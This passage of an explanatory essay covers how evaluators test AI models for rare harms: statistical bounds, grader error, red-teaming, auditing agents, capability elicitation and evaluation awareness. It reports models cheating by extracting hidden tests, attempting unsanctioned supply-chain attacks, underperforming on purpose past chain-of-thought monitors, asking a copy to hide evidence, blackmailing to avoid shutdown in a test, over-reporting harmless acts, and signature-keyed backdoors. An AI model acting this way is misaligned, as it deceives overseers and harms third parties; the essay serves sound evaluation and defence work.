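An outsider may also need to test a customised version of an open model, such as one a bank has trained further on its own loan decisions. Training a new autoencoder for every version would be expensive, but an existing one may still work. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used unchanged verbalisers on 12 customised models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions tested. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead described the difference between a customised model's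 activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most such models.

A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, so it is easier to find than a bank's reliance on postcodes. Every application includes a postcode, so a description that mentions it shows only that the model has read it. To test for reliance, the evaluator would still have to change the postcode, either in the application or in the activations, and count the refusals.

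When a vendor cites an autoencoder's descriptions as evidence about its own model, the evaluator should ask for the full set, since the vendor could have picked a few striking excerpts from descriptions of thousands of tokens. The vendor should also state which layer it read. On six of the secret-word models, Bazzani and Mossing's standard autoencoder revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer they had trained it on. A vendor that read only one layer and found no sign of a hidden motive may have missed evidence in another.

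## How many clean tests a claim of low harm needs

Even an explanation that matches a model's activations doesn't show how often the model does harm. To measure that, an evaluator sends the model many requests and counts the harmful answers. A well-trained model often gives none, but it may still do a great deal of harm once millions of people use it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each request, and an evaluator runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator wants the highest p that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

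(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

At any higher rate, the tests would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer, so the evaluator can rule those rates out with 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen an adverse event with a procedure. The table applies the rule to a model that receives 100 million requests a day.

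| Highest rate still possible | Clean tests needed | Harmful answers this rate would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 300 | 1 million a day |
| 0.1 per cent | 3,000 | 100,000 a day |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 a day |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | One every ten days |

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Any failure also raises the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence takes 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For a limit of 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the numbers are about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300. The evaluator should fix the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good will overstate their confidence.

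The bound is an upper limit on the rate of harm, not an estimate of it. A run of 3,000 clean tests is compatible with 100,000 harmful answers a day or with none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends including what is already known about the risk in the calculation. That is good advice for a vendor planning its own safeguards, but an outside evaluator should still publish the plain bound, because the vendor's prior belief that the model is safe is part of what the evaluator is checking.

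Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a vendor has halved a harm rate. If the old rate was 1 per cent, 520 clean tests multiply the odds that the rate was halved rather than unchanged by about 14. If the old rate was 0.1 per cent, they multiply those odds by only 1.3. A test that gives good evidence about a common harm can therefore be nearly worthless for a rare one.

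### Tests that repeat one another

The rule of three assumes that each test is independent of the others. Evaluators often write a few scenarios and have software reword them, and a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the next one safely too. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group (from 0 for none to 1 for identical results), the effective sample size is

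n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each. If the results for different wordings of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the prompts count as about 194 independent tests, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. If the correlation is 1, they count as 100 tests and the bound is 3 per cent.

An evaluator can't estimate the correlation ρ from a run with no failures, because the results don't vary. The evaluator can use an estimate from a weaker model that failed some of the same prompts or, more cautiously, count each scenario as a single test.

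Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, so its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another test, the standard error rose by only a tenth.

Rewording questions can still reveal risks that an evaluator would miss by trying only the original wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. One rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a harmful answer from 0.02 to 45 per cent.

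Agents are harder to assess because each step depends on earlier ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agent tasks from its method for this reason. If an agent takes 500 safe actions in one session, they count as closer to one clean test than to 500.

### Harm that the grader misses

Another language model usually grades the answers, because people can't read 3,000 of them quickly. If the grader catches a share s of the harmful answers, the tests detect harm at a rate of s × p, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). With a grader that catches 80 per cent of harmful answers, the bound for 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent.

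That is a modest correction, but some graders are much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge of customer-service-style transactions that caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If a grader caught a fifth of harmful answers, the bound would be 0.5 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is also uncertain. If a grader caught 40 of 50 known harmful answers, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 67 per cent, which would make the bound 0.15 per cent.

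Graders also raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for both errors with a standard formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers the grader catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. The correction also works poorly for rare harms. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, a grader with 80 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity will flag about 32 of 3,000 answers, and about 30 of those will be harmless. People should therefore read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest.

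### Users who try again

As with the attempts to hijack GPT-6 Astra, a low rate per request gives little protection against a user who can keep trying. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

Angell and colleagues tried this on five small open models with 313 harmful questions and no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the questions. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

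Grading errors could account for some of this. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would by itself make 63 per cent of the questions look harmful. The much lower figure for Olmo, however, suggests this grader was usually more accurate than that. The models also ran without the filters and account bans that a commercial service can use to stop someone who asks 10,000 times.

An average rate of 0.1 per cent also doesn't show what an attacker has to do to succeed. If every harmful question has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, anyone who keeps asking will eventually get an answer. If one question in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, repeating a question doesn't help, and the attacker has to find the one that works. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only by running each prompt many times.

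### Which requests the rate describes

A harm rate depends on both the model and the mix of requests it receives. If a tenth of real users ask about medicines but no test prompts cover the topic, 3,000 clean tests set no upper limit on how often the model gives harmful advice about medicines.

Real use is the best source of realistic prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. They then predicted from these replies how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Most predictions for three GPT-5-series models were within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed.

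The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned how often the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, so realistic prompts are not enough if the tools around the model behave differently. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was usually more accurate where rates had changed by half or more.

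Outsiders don't have the vendor's conversations, but they can use public ones. With WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. That is good enough to identify which common problems deserve attention. The public data is less informative about agents, which it barely covers.

Testing a model on ordinary requests, however many, doesn't show what a determined attacker could get from it. Suppose one odd string of characters defeats a model's safeguards every time, but ordinary users type it only once in a billion requests. An attacker who knows the string would still succeed on the first try and could post it online for others. Testing against attackers therefore requires a deliberate search for such inputs.

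### Measuring rates too low to sample

Evaluators can sometimes avoid running millions of tests by making failures more common and then correcting for it. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 100 times more likely than the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would find no failures 95 per cent of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights.

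In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare behaviours occur, using only an ordinary account. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, create variations on them and repeat. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final set exceeds the danger threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 per cent. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the behaviour they measured was runaway or repetitive text, and they generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure. They warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

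### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that the tests were too small to contain. Even a prompt that the model answers safely has some chance of producing a harmful answer on another run, which they call its elicitation probability. They measure this for each test prompt, convert it to a score, and look at how quickly the highest scores rise as prompts get rarer:

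score = −log(−log(elicitation probability))

On this scale, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01 per cent chance of eliciting harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance. Extending the line gives about 0.6 per cent for the worst in 10,000 and 2 per cent for the worst in 100,000. An evaluator can therefore forecast a serious weakness from 1,000 clean tests.

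Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model's replies.

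Later tests give mixed results. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer, rather than the chance of the fixed sentence. They found that results on one set of prompts predicted the worst case in another set well. But the second set was only about twice as large as the first, and rewordings of the same question could appear in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test with real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and about 60 times too low in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

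They identify two reasons why forecasts can be too low. The scores may curve upwards beyond the tested range, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32 per cent of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none. Failures can be very concentrated. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that about 82 per cent of one model's failures on a type of school maths problem occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

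A forecast of high risk is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a forecast of low risk only weakly supports a vendor's claim. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecasts become accurate, which worked in their experiments on models with up to 8 billion weights. They recommend checking such models with measurements not used in training, since a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

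### Reporting the result

Evaluation results still often appear without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing software to calculate them. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n)

When the tests find no failures, this method gives zero plus or minus zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For 3,000 clean tests, the Wilson interval runs from zero to 0.13 per cent. Miller advises publishing the number of questions and the number of groups they came from, which lets readers check whether the interval is too narrow.

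*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, shows how to report a small number of failures. Human raters found 13 failures in 360 cases, or 3.61 per cent, with an interval from 1.94 to 6.10 per cent. One way of running the models produced 6 failures in 72 cases, and the ordinary way produced 1 in 72. The interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, which is too wide to conclude that harm rose sixfold or that the two ways were equally safe. The paper therefore treats the difference as a reason for further study.

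Evaluators should report each harm separately. A total of 10,000 clean tests suggests a bound of 0.03 per cent, but if only 100 of them concerned biological weapons, the bound for that harm is 3 per cent. A vendor that wants 95 per cent confidence that ten harms are all below 0.1 per cent needs about 5,300 clean tests for each, instead of the 3,000 needed for a single harm. The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives results for a strict definition that counts only harmful answers, a medium one that adds failures to refuse, and a broad one that adds gibberish.

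The report should also count refusals of harmless requests against the model, because a model that refuses everything passes every test for harmful answers. If 100 million people each ask a harmless question and a new filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the questions, a million people go without an answer, and some of them may have needed medical or safety advice. The evaluator should measure how often the model refuses ordinary requests with the same safeguards switched on, so that readers can weigh those refusals against the reduction in harm.

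### What to compare the rate with

If a model gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1 per cent of its answers, or once in 1,000, that rate is hard to judge without knowing how often a search engine or a doctor does the same. A regulator that demanded near-perfection from the model alone might push patients towards a worse source. The fairest test is to put the same questions to the model and the alternative, and have graders judge the answers without knowing where they came from. For misuse, evaluators can compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, since a model adds little danger by repeating information that anyone can find in a library.

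Comparing a model's rate of harmful answers with that of doctors requires many answers when harm is rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent, an evaluator needs about 23,500 answers from the model and as many from doctors. Few studies could pay doctors to write that many, so human baselines are most practical for fairly common errors.

For catastrophic harms, it is not enough for a model to be as safe as an existing source, such as a human expert. A model can answer millions of people, far more than an expert can advise, and all of them can exploit the same weakness. The model could therefore cause far more harm in total, even if it were no more likely than an expert to help with any one dangerous request. A comparison can still show whether the model gives attackers abilities they lacked, but it can't establish that the resulting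 number of disasters is acceptable.

Clean tests also cannot show that a model is safe enough when the tolerable harm rate is extremely low. Ruling out a rate of one catastrophe per billion requests would take 3 billion clean tests, a month of traffic for the model in the table. Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and require other kinds of evidence. One option is a more discriminating test. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one. If that attack fails once, the odds that the model is the safe one rise ninefold. Getting the same shift from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them when the question is whether a vendor has halved a harm rate of 0.1 per cent.

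## Searching for harm that routine tests miss

Testing with ordinary prompts can't rule out a very rare harm, so evaluators also have to search for the situations most likely to cause it. For example, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target when OpenAI tested for this. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding contrasts independent findings of this kind with OpenAI's praise of the model for "respecting task boundaries". Both results can be true because each covers only the tasks its testers thought of.

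Testers sample requests to estimate how often a model does harm, and they search to find the worst thing it will do. If they try 3,000 attacks and all of them fail, they can't use the rule of three to conclude that fewer than one attack in 1,000 would work. The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of what the model will face, and testers can't sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

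### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers play the part of attackers. A virologist in this role can ask a model follow-up questions, notice where its answers would fail in a laboratory, and judge whether they would help someone make a weapon. Such experts are scarce and expensive. They also miss harms outside their field and attacks that take longer to develop than their contract lasts.

OpenAI believes that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. On one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, it found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol 59 per cent. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing, which would reveal whether an old weakness had returned but wouldn't uncover a new one.

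A clean red-team result can become outdated when attackers get better tools. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. A human team that found nothing in January would have learned little about how well the same safeguards would resist that technique. A red-team report should therefore state how long the team worked, what access and tools it had, and how close its best attempt came to succeeding.

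### Automated auditing agents

Language models can now do much of the searching. Anthropic released two open-source tools for this in 2025, Petri and Bloom. A user of Petri writes a short instruction, such as checking whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model plays the other people in a long conversation with the model under test and simulates the tools that model uses, and a judge model scores the transcript. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios meant to provoke it, and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Petri is better suited to exploring, while Bloom is better suited to measuring a problem the evaluator already suspects.

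When Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions, some models attempted to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company dumping clean water into the sea. They seemed to respond to the familiar pattern of a scandal rather than to any harm.

Automated audits can cost as little as CHIVE's investigations, about a dollar or two each. But an auditor model tends to repeat the same kinds of scenario, so a thousand conversations may contain far fewer independent tests. The scenarios can also look artificial, which may alert the model being audited that it is in a test.

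An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much these agents miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had such agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic, agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of investigations, without access to the training data that had implanted it. Agents without the descriptions did so less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The descriptions mainly helped the agents connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

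Repeating the audit would help up to a point. If each investigation had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, 20 investigations would have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report. But the evaluator would still have to identify which reports were correct. In this experiment the grader had the answer, which nobody has in a real audit.

### What the Zero Energy test proved

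The third way to search is to switch off the safeguards and test what the model can do, though the result doesn't show what the public could get from the released product.

In December 2026, AISI published the results of such a test on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its completed runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol never broke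 in.

The result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI's finding concerns the second criterion. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had written only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

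Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result proves that the models can compromise a hardened network from such a foothold, and failures in later tests wouldn't disprove that. It doesn't show that they could get in from outside or evade human defenders.

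AISI would have learned much less if the models had failed, because models can fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. They might have run out of time, had poor tools, hit a fault in the simulation or held back because they recognised a test. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Twelve failures in a row also offer limited reassurance, because they are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to 22 per cent. At 22 per cent, an attacker would need only four or five attempts on average to succeed. Proving that a model is safe is harder than proving that it is dangerous, because it requires accounting for every method an attacker might use rather than finding one success under realistic conditions.

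A failure on one hard test also doesn't predict failure on another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security testing company Irregular, found that Astra solved 39 per cent of the company's Hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. A reader who saw only the Elite result might have concluded that Astra was not much more dangerous than Sol.

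### How hard the evaluator tried

A failed attempt is better evidence that a model can't do a task when the evaluator has put more effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. The simplest way is to let the model try again. When AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, an earlier and more weakly defended network, it succeeded in three. At a 30 per cent success rate, three attempts would all fail 34 per cent of the time, so an evaluator who stopped after three could easily have reported that the model could not do it.

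Letting each attempt run for longer can matter even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes one model that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, could reliably handle cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could handle tasks that take a person about four hours. Around 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with Irregular, also found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

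A fixed token budget hides the most worrying abilities first, because agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks while short tasks are tested fairly. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a vendor that compares two models on a small budget may understate how much more dangerous the new one is.

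Better tools and prompts can have a similar effect. An agent may need software that lets it run code, keep notes and recover from errors. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its agent software, Codex, for outside tests, presumably because unsuitable software could make a model look weaker than it is.

No evaluator can show that every possible improvement has been tried, but one check that helps is to plot the score against the budget. A score that is still rising when testing stops is only a lower limit on what the model can do. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is adequate if a larger budget would barely change it, and AISI is trying to establish "minimum informative budgets" on the same principle. On HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, the score of every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most when an agent can check its own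 work, for example by running a program.

A flat curve shows only that more of the same method wouldn't help. An evaluator should try at least one quite different set-up and check whether refusals or broken tools caused the failed runs, since such failures aren't evidence about the model's ability. The budget should be at least what a plausible attacker could spend. A test that stopped at $20 a run would be poor evidence of what a criminal group willing to spend $10,000 could do with the model.

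These checks assume that the model is trying to do well. OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra can fail on purpose when instructed to, and that a monitor reading its chain of thought misses most of the deliberately wrong answers. A model that did this without being told to would produce a flat curve at any budget.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's unstable score

A model can also make its score meaningless by cheating. METR scores models by "time horizon", the length of task they can complete in half of their attempts, measured in hours of skilled human work. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

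METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

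None of the three treatments is right for every claim. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants to know how often the model will do honest work, but it is poor support for a claim that the model lacks an ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids that mistake but removes evidence where it is scarcest. Counting them as successes makes sense if the question is whether the model can get the result by any means, but the score then measures skill at breaking tests as much as skill at programming.

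METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the vendor's own numbers. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR made no changes to its conclusions at OpenAI's request. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

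AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem extends beyond METR's tasks. An evaluator needs to decide before testing how to count cheating, and should search the transcripts of successful runs as carefully as those of failed ones.

### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is stated when the model writes in its chain of thought that a scenario looks artificial, and unstated when signs of it appear only in the activations.

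Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, using their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. For each transcript, they generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and a grader flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

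| What Opus 4.6 was doing | Transcripts with signs of recognition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26 per cent |
| A test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding | 16 per cent |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4 per cent (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1 per cent |

Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so those flags were understandable false alarms. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 sets of tests. On seven of those ten, the model never stated a suspicion, so an evaluator who searched only the written text would have concluded that recognition was absent.

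The exception was a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. There, the model stated its suspicions more often than the autoencoder detected them, partly because 50 tokens are a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. Even tokens right next to a stated suspicion did not always produce a description that mentioned suspicion, so the method misses some cases.

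### Three checks on the measurement

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief, and checked whether the measurement changed accordingly.

They first compared tests with real use and found more signs of recognition in the tests. This is the weakest check because tests differ from real conversations in many other ways. For example, a description might mention a benchmark just because the input is laid out like an exam question.

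They then found a direction in the model's activations for evaluation awareness by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not. Shifting the activations towards awareness raised the measurement on all six sets of tests they tried, and shifting them the other way lowered it. This held even on tests where the model did not say it suspected a test.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 sets of tests to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measurement fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets, although several of the drops were small enough that they could be due to chance.

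Together these checks are fairly good evidence that the measurement rises and falls with recognition. But a figure of 16 per cent does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 16 per cent of the time. The figure depends on an arbitrary rule, which flags a sign in any one of 50 tokens. If the signs were spread evenly and independently, reading 100 tokens would raise the same result to 29 per cent. Evaluators can use the measurement to find out which of two tests a model recognises more easily, but not to calculate how many of its good results to discount.

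An outsider could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. This requires no internal access, but the question can prompt the model to detect clues it had overlooked, and the method works only if the model answers honestly.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. For example, knowing that a chemistry question comes from a benchmark doesn't change the answer. Comparing runs with and without signs of awareness doesn't show whether awareness affected behaviour. The most contrived scenarios may both raise suspicion and give the model the strongest temptation to misbehave, so awareness and misconduct could rise together without one affecting the other.

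The evaluator has to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. peralice did this by describing the environment as part of a benchmark, which made Fable 5.2 behave much better but hardly affected Fable 5.1. The same degree of awareness might therefore affect one model much more than its predecessor. An evaluator with internal access can instead suppress the model's internal direction for test awareness and check whether misconduct rises, using a random direction as a control. But this may also reduce the model's general caution, which would make the model look worse than it is.

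Anthropic's figure of 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 is meant to measure whether recognising a test influences the model's behaviour, not only whether the model recognises it. But, as cheema objected, the figure doesn't show whether the model behaves better or worse as a result. A model might behave worse in a test if it concluded that nobody could get hurt.

Good results are the hardest to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. METR found Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it could have learned to hide them. In one incident OpenAI reported, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Apollo Research had a similar worry about Astra's low rate of falsified data.

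Evaluators cannot rely on behaviour alone if misconduct is reassuring and good conduct is worrying because the model may merely be getting better at evading monitors. METR concluded that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether this is happening, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Making tests more realistic can help, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they rewrote prompts. But they did not change the system prompts, and a model can find clues elsewhere that it is being tested. When AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite initial countermeasures.

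Realism can also be dangerous. In the cybersecurity test where Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations, AISI had given it live internet access. AISI kept the internet off in the Zero Energy test, which was safer but gave the models one more reason to suspect a simulation.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations, which avoids inventing users and situations. But this method tests only situations that users have already brought to an earlier model, so it is least useful for rare, high-stakes opportunities to do harm, which are the reason evaluators build artificial scenarios.

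An evaluator who measures a model's awareness of being tested from its activations can compare several versions of a test and keep the one that produces the least awareness. But the measurement could lose its value if the vendor trained the model to score low on it, because the model might still recognise tests in a way that the measurement no longer detected.

### Faults that testing cannot feasibly find

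Even a model that can't tell it is being tested could contain a fault that tests miss, if someone planted it carefully enough. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions, and the company secretly sets up the model to approve any applicant who makes tiny, specific changes to an application.

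The construction relies on digital signatures, strings that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature in small details of the input. If it finds one, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise the model behaves exactly like a clean one. An evaluator who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which would take around 2¹²⁸ guesses at a common level of security.

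More formally, for any tester with realistic computing power,

|P(tester reports a fault, faulty model) − P(tester reports a fault, clean model)| ≤ ε

where ε becomes negligible as the secret key gets longer. Testers could report faults in every model or in none, but they could not tell the two models apart.

This result assumes that forging digital signatures is infeasible, as much of internet security does, and that the tester has only black-box access. Someone who could read the weights might notice the added component. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed faults that a tester could not detect even with the weights and training data. That proof covers only certain simpler kinds of model, not large language models, and requires further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

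The theorem shows that such faults can exist, but not how common they are. Ordinary training involves no secret key, and nothing in it pushes a model to develop a signature check. An accidental flaw may be rare and hard to find, but nothing guarantees that a search will fail, and red-teamers regularly find such flaws. The theorem is therefore neither evidence that Claude or GPT models contain hidden faults nor a reason not to test them.

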